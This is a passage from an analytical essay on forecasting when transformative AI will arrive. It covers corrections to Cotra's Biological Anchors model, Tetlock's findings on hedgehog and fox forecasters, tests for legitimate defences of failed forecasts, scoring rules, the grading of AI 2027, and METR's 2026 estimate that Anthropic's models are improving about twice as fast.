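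In 2022 Alexander tried changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors and none to one of the brain-sized ones, cut the ceiling on spending to a tenth, and lowered economic growth. He also made hardware improve more slowly and algorithms improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Most of his changes delayed AI, but faster algorithmic progress partly offset them, so the small shift doesn't show that the model is robust. To find out which input mattered most, he would have had to change them one at a time.

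*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, from February 2022, pointed out that Cotra had used single numbers for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend. Her final distribution therefore included her uncertainty about the computation needed, but not about these three trends. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made the same criticism, and guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

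### Karnofsky's defence

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms. He thought that nobody would build transformative AI by the blind trial and error whose cost the report estimated. He also thought that computation was probably not the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough or a shortage of training data could easily move the date. He found the report useful for ruling out extreme views about timing.

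If Cotra's trends held, developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and they would have had forty years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He gave his own probabilities and the range of views he could sympathise with.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
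|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | 33–90% |

This defence works much better against people who expected AI to take centuries than against people who expected it soon. A route that needs less computation could only bring the date forward, so the requirements of a route that needs a lot of computation are a reasonable guide to how late AI might arrive, but a poor guide to how early. Karnofsky's limit of 50% by 2036 relied partly on the claim that there would hardly be enough computation by then for long-horizon training. That claim depended on the growth rates, which he expected later work to refine without changing the overall picture.

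### What the data showed

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what companies planned next. Most of his corrections also apply to Cotra's report. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year.

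Both had come close on spending and the price of computation, so they had largely foreseen the boom in data centres. They had not accounted for companies extending their training runs. Their largest error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, when it had tripled every year. Physical computation alone had grown 3.6-fold a year, as much as they had expected from hardware and algorithms together.

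A simple calculation shows how much this matters for a gap of twelve orders of magnitude:

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

The gap takes about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Changing the inputs separately shows how much each contributes to the ten-year difference. The first figure for physical computation is the 3.6-fold total divided by the 1.3-fold growth from algorithms.

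| Assumptions | Physical computation, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical computation corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms at Hernandez and Brown's rate | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3.0-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 |
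| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting only the assumed rate of algorithmic progress removes nine of the ten years. Cotra couldn't have known the true rate in 2020, but using the 16-month halving time from her main source would have removed about four.

Counting from 2020, the two growth rates give 2042 and 2032. The first date is a decade earlier than the report's median because the calculation keeps growth constant, whereas Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and eventually reach a ceiling. The second is similarly optimistic because no company can keep multiplying its spending forever. Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model.

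Alexander traces the error to the use of AlexNet as a benchmark. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. By 2020, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains for it, but large gains remained at the frontier.

These comparisons test the model's inputs but not its date, because testing the date requires knowing when transformative AI arrives. The view that 2052 is too late rests on more recent forecasts. Arrival in 2030 wouldn't by itself refute a distribution that gave a 10% chance by 2031, but it would count against the model, which gave a low probability to something many forecasters now expect.

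### The argument over the method in 2026

Alexander concluded in February 2026 that one badly estimated parameter had spoiled a mostly sound model. AI had improved largely because companies used more computation, as Cotra expected, and progress had been smooth enough to measure. The strange anchors hardly affected the result, because the high and low ones cancelled out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. Alexander thought the method might have worked as intended here, though he admitted it might have been luck.

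A critic replied to him that averaging rough measurements or rival assumptions doesn't help if the process that generates them is no longer connected to the subject. A rough calculation with five inputs, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But if one input has nothing to do with the question, the result can be off by any amount.

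The critic cited as evidence the evolution anchor, which is mostly computation by nematodes. How much nematodes compute has no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved, and even less on what an AI company must spend. The critic thought that including such a number should have lowered confidence in the other anchors, and that balancing it with an equally doubtful number at the other end did not help.

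They also disagreed about whether the way AI develops had changed. Around 2024, companies began letting AIs compute for longer before answering, and METR's time horizons started growing faster. The critic thought this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted, since Cotra's model covered only the computation used in training. Alexander thought it was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Either way, the change can't explain Crox's result, because his correction gets to 2030 by using larger inputs in the same kind of model.

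The critic added that Yudkowsky had been right about the timing and Cotra wrong. Yudkowsky was right that the report's date was more likely to be too late than too early. But he had also suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, and it did not. As Alexander describes it, Yudkowsky argued that AI would come before 2050 either because existing methods worked quickly or because somebody found a better one. So far existing methods have worked quickly, although Yudkowsky thought a better method was the more likely route. Being right about the direction of one forecast's error is weak evidence that he had the better forecasting method.

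### Where the report was too confident

Cotra spread the computation needed over more than a dozen orders of magnitude, but gave algorithms a fixed rate of improvement. She therefore understated parameter uncertainty in the input she said she had studied least.

The table of anchors gives a rough idea of the effect. Ten years of 3.6-fold annual growth from 10²³ operations reaches about 4 × 10²⁸, which is above the median of only the lifetime anchor, with 5% of the weight. Ten years of 10.7-fold annual growth reaches about 2 × 10³³, which is above the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, with 30–35% of the weight together. If Cotra had given the faster rate even a one-in-four chance and kept the same anchors and weights, the probability by 2030 on this crude count would have risen from 5% to about 12%.

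Part of the error was structural, though. Christiano's chess example implies that no single rate of algorithmic progress applies to every level of ability, so a wider range around AlexNet's rate might still have excluded the rate at the frontier. The model also had no term for longer training runs. In a review of *Draft report on AI timelines*, a reader urged people to extend Cotra's framework and change its inputs instead of averaging its date with dates from other models. Crox's correction supports that advice, because averaging with the models of the time that predicted slower progress would have made the forecast worse.

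The corrected date of 2030 is hardly a test of the anchors, so the critic's doubts about them remain unanswered. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than Cotra's median, the date moves about five years later at the growth rate she expected, but only three years later at the rate Epoch AI measured. Faster growth makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the anchors, so even a badly wrong anchor could produce a date close to 2030.

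## Defending a favoured model

Alexander may well be right that the Biological Anchors report had a mostly sound model spoiled by one badly estimated parameter. But people can explain almost any missed forecast this way, because every model has parameters and every forecast has conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years and recorded how they defended their theories when the forecasts failed.

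### Tetlock's study

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts, and he published his results in the book *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005.

According to Collins's summary of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible answers, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, a question might ask whether a country's growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities matched how often the events happened. He also scored them for discrimination, which rewards high probabilities for events that happen and low ones for events that don't.

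The experts did barely better than someone who gives every answer one chance in three, and on some measures they did worse. They were about as accurate as well-informed people from other fields, and much less accurate than good statistical models. Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

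Experience made little difference to forecasters' accuracy, but their style of thinking mattered. Tetlock divided forecasters into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and explain as much as they can with it, while foxes know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs were notably weak at long-range forecasting in their own field. Someone who has spent a year building a single model of AI timelines is in much the same position as those hedgehogs.

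Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds after an event, compared with how far Bayes' theorem said they should have.

| | Share of the required change after a successful forecast | After a failed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 80% | 19% |
| Foxes | 60% | 59% |

An invented example shows how much the hedgehogs' imbalance matters. An expert starts with 50% confidence in a favourite theory and 50% in a rival. Eight events follow, alternately favouring the expert's theory and the rival, and each is three times as likely under the theory it favours as under the other. The evidence cancels out, so a perfect Bayesian ends at 50% confidence in the favourite theory. An expert who updates at the foxes' rates ends at about 47%, and one who updates at the hedgehogs' rates ends at 90%.

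### Seven ways to explain a miss

LeCompte lists seven defences that the experts used. The examples here are invented, and imagine a forecaster who had predicted AGI by 2027.

| Defence | What the forecaster might say in 2028 |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I was assuming that companies would keep spending more." |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have expected a war over Taiwan." |
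| It almost happened | "One company was a few months away when its money ran out." |
| Only the timing was off | "It will be here by 2031." |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Progress in AI is too erratic to forecast." |
| It was the right mistake | "Preparing too early is better than preparing too late." |
| It was bad luck | "I said 80%, and the other 20% came up." |

Barnes & Noble's first-chapter excerpt, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, describes similar defences among supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their boldest predictions about weapons of mass destruction had failed. Some said the weapons would still turn up, while others said Iraq had moved them to Syria. A third group admitted they had overestimated the arsenal but thought it had been prudent to do so.

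Hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did. They also wanted credit for their own near misses but didn't allow rivals the same excuse. Successful forecasts can also come close to failing, so a fair scorer has to count those cases as well as the near misses.

### Objections to the study

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock deliberately left out "dumb questions", on which experts would have done far better than random guessing. He also divided the possible answers into sensible ranges, so a random guesser could not give an absurd answer. In the book's one major comparison with laypeople, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did much worse than the experts and worse than chance. Caplan's objection is a good reason not to conclude that expertise is worthless. It has less bearing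 on the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, because both faced the same kinds of question.

Another economist, John Cochrane, defended the hedgehogs by suggesting that their real skill is in conditional forecasts, such as what will follow if a government adopts some policy. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that this was possible but very hard to test. A government rarely enacts exactly the policy the forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster who is wrong has plenty of "wiggle room" to say the condition was never met. They also doubted the idea because they knew of no evidence that experts predict policy changes better than other events.

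Tschoegl and Armstrong think hedgehogs may be useful because they are stubborn. Tschoegl worked in Tokyo as an economist for a bank, whose clients read several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He and Armstrong say the clients' approach was roughly to consult four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and average the six forecasts. A hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus adds nothing to the panel. The approach works for a client who reads all six, but someone who reads only the optimist gets a badly skewed forecast.

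Later evidence also casts doubt on the two types themselves. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who forecast 199 world events over two years. How fox-like the participants considered themselves had no significant relation to their accuracy. A test of open-minded thinking did predict accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.10, or about 1% of the variation. The comparison with Tetlock is inexact because these questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, whereas his hedgehogs did worst at long range. The fox–hedgehog measure is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes one question with a five-point scale but reports scores as high as 6. Frequent updating, however, was among the main predictors of accuracy, so there is better evidence that forecasters should be ready to change their minds than that there are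 two kinds of expert.

### When a defence is legitimate

Any of the seven defences may be true. Wars do interrupt projects, and a forecaster who is 80% confident should be wrong one time in five. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists routinely protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, and that they are often right to. He called such a change progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if it only accounts for the failure.

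The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier provides an example of each. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by assuming another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. The two defences had the same form, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed. Both were legitimate when Le Verrier made them, because he told other astronomers what to look for, but defending Vulcan became less reasonable with every failed search.

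By this standard, the repair of Biological Anchors is incomplete, because it explains the original error but nobody can check the corrected date yet.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that the rule has no deadline. A degenerating theory may always recover, so its defenders can keep asking for more time. A forecaster does the same by saying that only the timing was off. Giving a full probability distribution partly solves this problem. If a model gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and it hasn't arrived by 2041, that is a serious error, whereas missing the median by a year means little.

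### Three tests for a defence

A calculation shows what makes a missed condition a good excuse. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2030 if investment keeps growing and 10% if it doesn't, and its author puts the chance of continued growth at 70%. A rival model gives 20% in either case, and agrees about investment. A reader who trusts the two equally sees 2030 pass without AGI. The first model had given this result a probability of

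0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34

and the rival had given it 0.8, so the first model's weight falls to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.8), or 30%. The weight changes again if the reader finds out what happened to investment.

| What the reader learns | Weight on the first model |
|---|---|
| Nothing about investment | 30% |
| Investment stopped growing | 53% |
| Investment kept growing | 11% |

The excuse is therefore worth a lot if it is true. Whether readers should accept it depends on three questions.

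When a forecaster defends a model by saying that a condition of the forecast wasn't met, it matters whether they stated that condition beforehand. Over several years, something always turns out differently from what the forecaster expected. Someone who looks for an excuse afterwards will therefore find one whether or not the model was sound, so finding one is hardly evidence for the model.

The difference between 11% and 53% depends entirely on whether other people can check that the condition failed. They can look up investment in company accounts, but not whether companies lacked determination.

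It matters whether the forecaster gave the condition a probability. Without the stated 70%, the author could claim in 2030 that continued growth had always been a long shot. But if its chance had been only 5%, the model's overall forecast would have been 14%, lower than the rival's. Stated probabilities also let readers notice when a forecaster makes excuses too often. If a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated conditions a 70% chance, at least eight of them should fail only about once in 600 tries.

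The AI Futures Project's condition of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" passes the first test. It only partly passes the second, because people could disagree about what counts as substantial. It fails the third, because the project chose to let readers estimate the probability of a slowdown themselves.

### How Ray Kurzweil graded himself

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 of them. He called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, giving himself a score of 86%.

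Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, had volunteers grade the same chapter and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the chapter into 172 statements and collected 531 judgements. About 43% were "true" or "weakly true", another 43% were "false" or "weakly false", and the volunteers couldn't decide on the rest. The two lists differ slightly, but far too little to explain the gap.

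Kurzweil's defences do poorly on all three tests. His category of "essentially correct" covered predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two of the deadline, an allowance he hadn't announced in 1999. He had also predicted supercomputers capable of 20 million billion calculations a second. In late 2009 the fastest machine on the public ranking ran at less than a tenth of that speed. Kurzweil replied that Google's computers combined were a supercomputer of that power, but Google didn't publish its total capacity, so outsiders couldn't check. In 2013 a single machine comfortably passed his figure. Admitting that his prediction was about four years early would have been a better and fairly creditable defence.

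Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so nobody can say whether he was well calibrated. Getting 43% of such specific statements right ten years ahead may be a good result, and it is close to what a forecaster who expected about half to come true would have predicted. When Stuart Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, the volunteers judged more than half of them false. Some of those, including several about conversation with computers, have since come true, so "only the timing was off" is a reasonable defence for them. But because the book gave no range of dates, readers can't tell how long a delay should count as a failure.

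### Too many caveats, and too little attention to them

A forecaster can also qualify a forecast so heavily that almost nothing could refute it, as in "AGI will arrive by 2030 unless regulation, war, recession or a shortage of data prevents it". A reader commenting on Caplan's post accused Tetlock's foxes of this, saying that they looked accurate only if one ignored their qualifications. Verbal qualifications can't explain the foxes' scores, because Tetlock scored only the probabilities they gave. However, when he asked experts to imagine many scenarios in detail, the foxes in particular gave each one too much probability, and the total came to well over 100%.

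Readers can add to the problem by ignoring caveats. One participant in a 2026 discussion of *AI 2027* complained that forecasters always make up some numbers and add a dozen caveats, and that readers then ignore the caveats and accuse them of claiming to be rigorous. Another replied that this depends on how forecasters present their work. The title "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to ignore, though even that would have understated it, since both main forecasters had more than a century between their 10% and 90% dates for superintelligence. The second participant has the better argument, because most people read the title and the headline date, so a caveat in an appendix protects the author's reputation much better than it informs the public. A critic of the April 2025 timelines model similarly asked its authors to put the most important assumptions at the front.

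The probability that a caveat matters limits how much it can change a forecast, but critics sometimes treat any admitted weakness as grounds for dismissing the whole model. If a model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, and some omitted factor has a 10% chance of making the model useless, the overall probability must lie between 54% and 64%. To bring it down to 10%, a critic has to argue that the omission is very likely to matter, not just point out that the forecasters acknowledged it.

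### Did the answer come before the model?

A more serious charge is that forecasters sometimes settle on an acceptable answer and then find parameters that produce it. After Alexander published his retrospective on Biological Anchors in February 2026, one reader suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the report's conclusion in advance. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, the reader argued, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date sounding reasonable. The reader was alleging ordinary motivated thinking, which people don't notice in themselves, rather than deliberate deception.

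The main evidence was Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation, and less of it to events. The reader found it suspicious that her date had moved in the same direction as opinion around her, though he acknowledged that her update came before the biggest shift in that opinion, which ChatGPT caused.

Alexander replied that he had taken the idea seriously but believed it less after looking into the details. Cotra had relied on the only study of algorithmic progress available, so she had little freedom to choose a convenient number, and even a generous reading of that study would have made her date too late. The reader answered that her 2022 update contained about five changes that made the date earlier, none of which was simply a faster rate for algorithms. She could therefore have reached an earlier date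 in 2020 in other ways.

Alexander slightly overstated how little choice Cotra had. She knew of a second study, although Christiano thought it implied similar or slightly slower progress, and she chose a slower rate of progress than her main source had measured. But she also assumed that the price of computation would fall faster than it recently had, which made her date earlier. Someone bending the inputs towards a late date would hardly have done that. Motives are a poor guide here anyway, because they are easy to find on both sides. Another participant had previously suspected that forecasters choose early dates because they want to live to see AGI.

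Yudkowsky criticised Open Philanthropy, which had sponsored the report, more than Cotra. He thought the people who select and reward a forecaster deserve more blame than the forecaster. An institution can get agreeable conclusions by hiring people who already hold them, without anyone adjusting a parameter, and inspecting a single report can't rule this out. One reply was that Cotra never claimed high confidence in her forecast, and that many people in the same community expected AGI even later than she did. She also mentioned in the report that some of her advisers expected it earlier. These facts count against the idea that she wrote to please her readers, but they don't show how much influence the report had inside Open Philanthropy.

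Kokotajlo then recalled that he had put his own parameters into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, forecasters didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. The same person can do both, and outsiders could more easily tell which had happened if forecasters recorded their expected date before building the model and had someone else set the inputs.

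### Remedies that people have tried

LeCompte reports limited evidence that Tetlock's scenario exercises reduced accuracy, especially among foxes, although imagining alternative scenarios should in principle make hedgehogs less attached to a single theory. Training and teamwork worked better in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied. Organisers randomly assigned some people to a short course in probability, which warned them about clinging to old beliefs, and some to teams whose members criticised one another's reasoning. Both groups forecast more accurately than people who received neither, and teamwork had the larger effect.

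In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would support each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the idea, had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023 they reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as mediator. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people, so each had been partly right.

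The Forecasting Research Institute tried the same approach on AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), bringing together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, for several weeks of discussion. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and narrow the gap, but one of the best was expected to narrow it by only about one percentage point. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%, so a good part of their disagreement was about timing. The AI groups were arguing about outcomes decades away, so they could not yet use data to check who was wrong, as Kahneman and Killingsworth could.

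Medicine offers strong evidence for registering a test in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main outcome beforehand, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other things may have changed too, but one would expect such a drop if researchers had been choosing the most flattering outcome after seeing the results.

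Forecasters have less reason to accept such discipline. Gardner and Tetlock proposed a public service that would score pundits the way consumer magazines rate products, but they expected famous pundits to stay away. A bad score would damage them, and even a good one would probably show them to be less accurate than their admirers believe. AI forecasters have been more willing to publish numbers, and the events in McCaslin and colleagues' conditional trees would already pass all three tests.

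## Testing and revising model weights against events

A forecaster who gives one model of AI timelines 80% of the weight can usually test it before AGI arrives, because most such models also imply something about the next year, such as how long a task the leading AIs will complete or how much AI will be speeding up research. Other people can check those predictions, and the results should change the weights. In November 2026, a single estimate of the pace of progress at one company led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier by a year or more.

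### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 80% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so forecasters use scoring rules, which turn a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by December 2027. If AI's apparent solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 holds up, his Brier score on that question is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

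The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, and worse forecasts score lower. On the same assumption, Todd's 7% scores ln 0.07, or −2.66, whereas 50% would have scored −0.69.

Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. The logarithmic rule penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong forecast more heavily. If Todd had said 0.1%, his Brier score would have been only slightly worse, at 0.998, but his logarithmic score would have fallen to −6.9. If he had said zero, his logarithmic score would have been minus infinity.

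The logarithmic score also shows how far to move model weights. The evidence shifts the odds between two models by a factor of e raised to the difference in their total scores. If a rival model had given 35% to the event that Todd gave 7%, the difference would be 1.61, and the odds would shift fivefold in the rival's favour.

### Tests that don't have to wait for AGI

Testing an intermediate prediction can change the weights only if the rival models differ on it. For example, the exponential and superexponential time-horizon curves that start at 15 minutes would score about the same on a measurement taken one year later. Predictions from one model also tend to succeed or fail together, so if ten of them depend on whether a single trend continues, ten successes provide little more evidence than one.

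Hindcasting tests a forecasting method against past events, so it gives results immediately. It has helped researchers test forecasts of solar prices. A forecaster who extended METR's long-run trend from the start of 2024, with AI time horizons doubling every 196 days, would have predicted 13-fold growth over two years. METR's later estimate for the period since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, implies about 300-fold growth. The 196-day estimate already includes AIs released after 2024, so a real forecaster without that data would probably have missed by even more.

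Hindcasts usually make a model look better than it is, because the modeller knows what happened and tends to choose equations that fit it. A failed hindcast is therefore more informative than a successful one. When titotal ran the April 2025 timelines model behind *AI 2027* backwards, the model failed badly, implying that AI had slowed down research in 2022.

Any score also needs a baseline. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions where a simple trend line scores 0.20, it has cut the error by a quarter. The curves that Epoch AI fitted to past measurements of AI capabilities would make good baselines. The simplest is a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. The rest bend upwards, some gradually and some exponentially. If a timelines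 model with dozens of parameters can't predict next year's scores better than the straight line, its short-term record is no reason to prefer it.

### The older record

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy concluded that past attempts reveal very little about whether people can forecast ten or more years ahead. Many old forecasts were too vague to score. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and hardly anyone compared the results with a baseline, so a high share of correct answers might have meant only that the questions were easy.

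In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, fewer than half had arrived on time, but in computing and communications about 80% had. Since "very likely" isn't a number, nobody can say how badly calibrated Kahn and Wiener were. Albright thought the computing forecasts did better because they followed long, steady trends in cost and performance, which a simple baseline would also have captured.

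### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent AI forecasts are much easier to score. In October 2026, Todd checked forecasts by experts, superforecasters, the public and AI company leaders against about 18 months of actual progress. He included his own forecasts, since he had joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
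| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

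Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both tests, but he still expected progress on FrontierMath years later than it came. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. What they said would happen within six months mostly took between six and 18 months.

This ranking is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. When nearly everything arrives early, a forecaster who habitually predicts the earliest dates will rank well even without insight. Todd also traces many of his misses to one question, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He had often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. A forecaster who got that question right would have done well on most of the table, so the table is closer to one or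 two independent tests than to five.

The questions are also weighted toward quantities that moved quickly. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The record is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated progress on tests and sales, but weaker evidence about when AI will transform the economy.

Todd also admits he misjudged what a steady trend looks like on a test. An early rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, but he tended to expect the later rise to be from 10% to 12%. Forecasters can make this mistake even when they have the right trend, and their forecasting scores won't show whether an error came from this mistake or from a bad model.

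### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a single detailed story, so nobody can give it a Brier or logarithmic score. They instead compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. If the scenario has a quantity doubling four times in a year and it actually doubles three times, events are moving at 75% of the scenario's pace on that measure.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 quantitative predictions for 2025. Averaging them by category gave 58–66% of the predicted pace, depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and they consider measures of AI capabilities more informative. By July newer data had raised their estimate to about 75%. In August the group put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures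 and how they are combined.

The group can use the pace of progress to estimate dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

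The scenario was wrong about more than the speed of events. It has the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among American companies at no more than two months. It also has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group found no sign of that. The scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

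Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and on these numbers he is right. But up to mid-2026 the scenario mostly extends trends that people who reject its ending would also have extended. It differs from their forecasts in how strongly AI speeds up AI research, and by the February grading that speedup had reached only about 17% of what the scenario predicted. Its authors attributed the shortfall partly to having overestimated how much AI was already helping when they published. The speedup measure is therefore more useful than the grading's average for choosing between models.

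Lifland and colleagues report that in November the same measure went from well behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. At least part of this change must be due to the difficulty of measuring the speedup.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

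METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included AIs from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its AIs less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR estimates a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, but only for well-specified tasks.

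The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but guessed that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

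Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI were among the material removed. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

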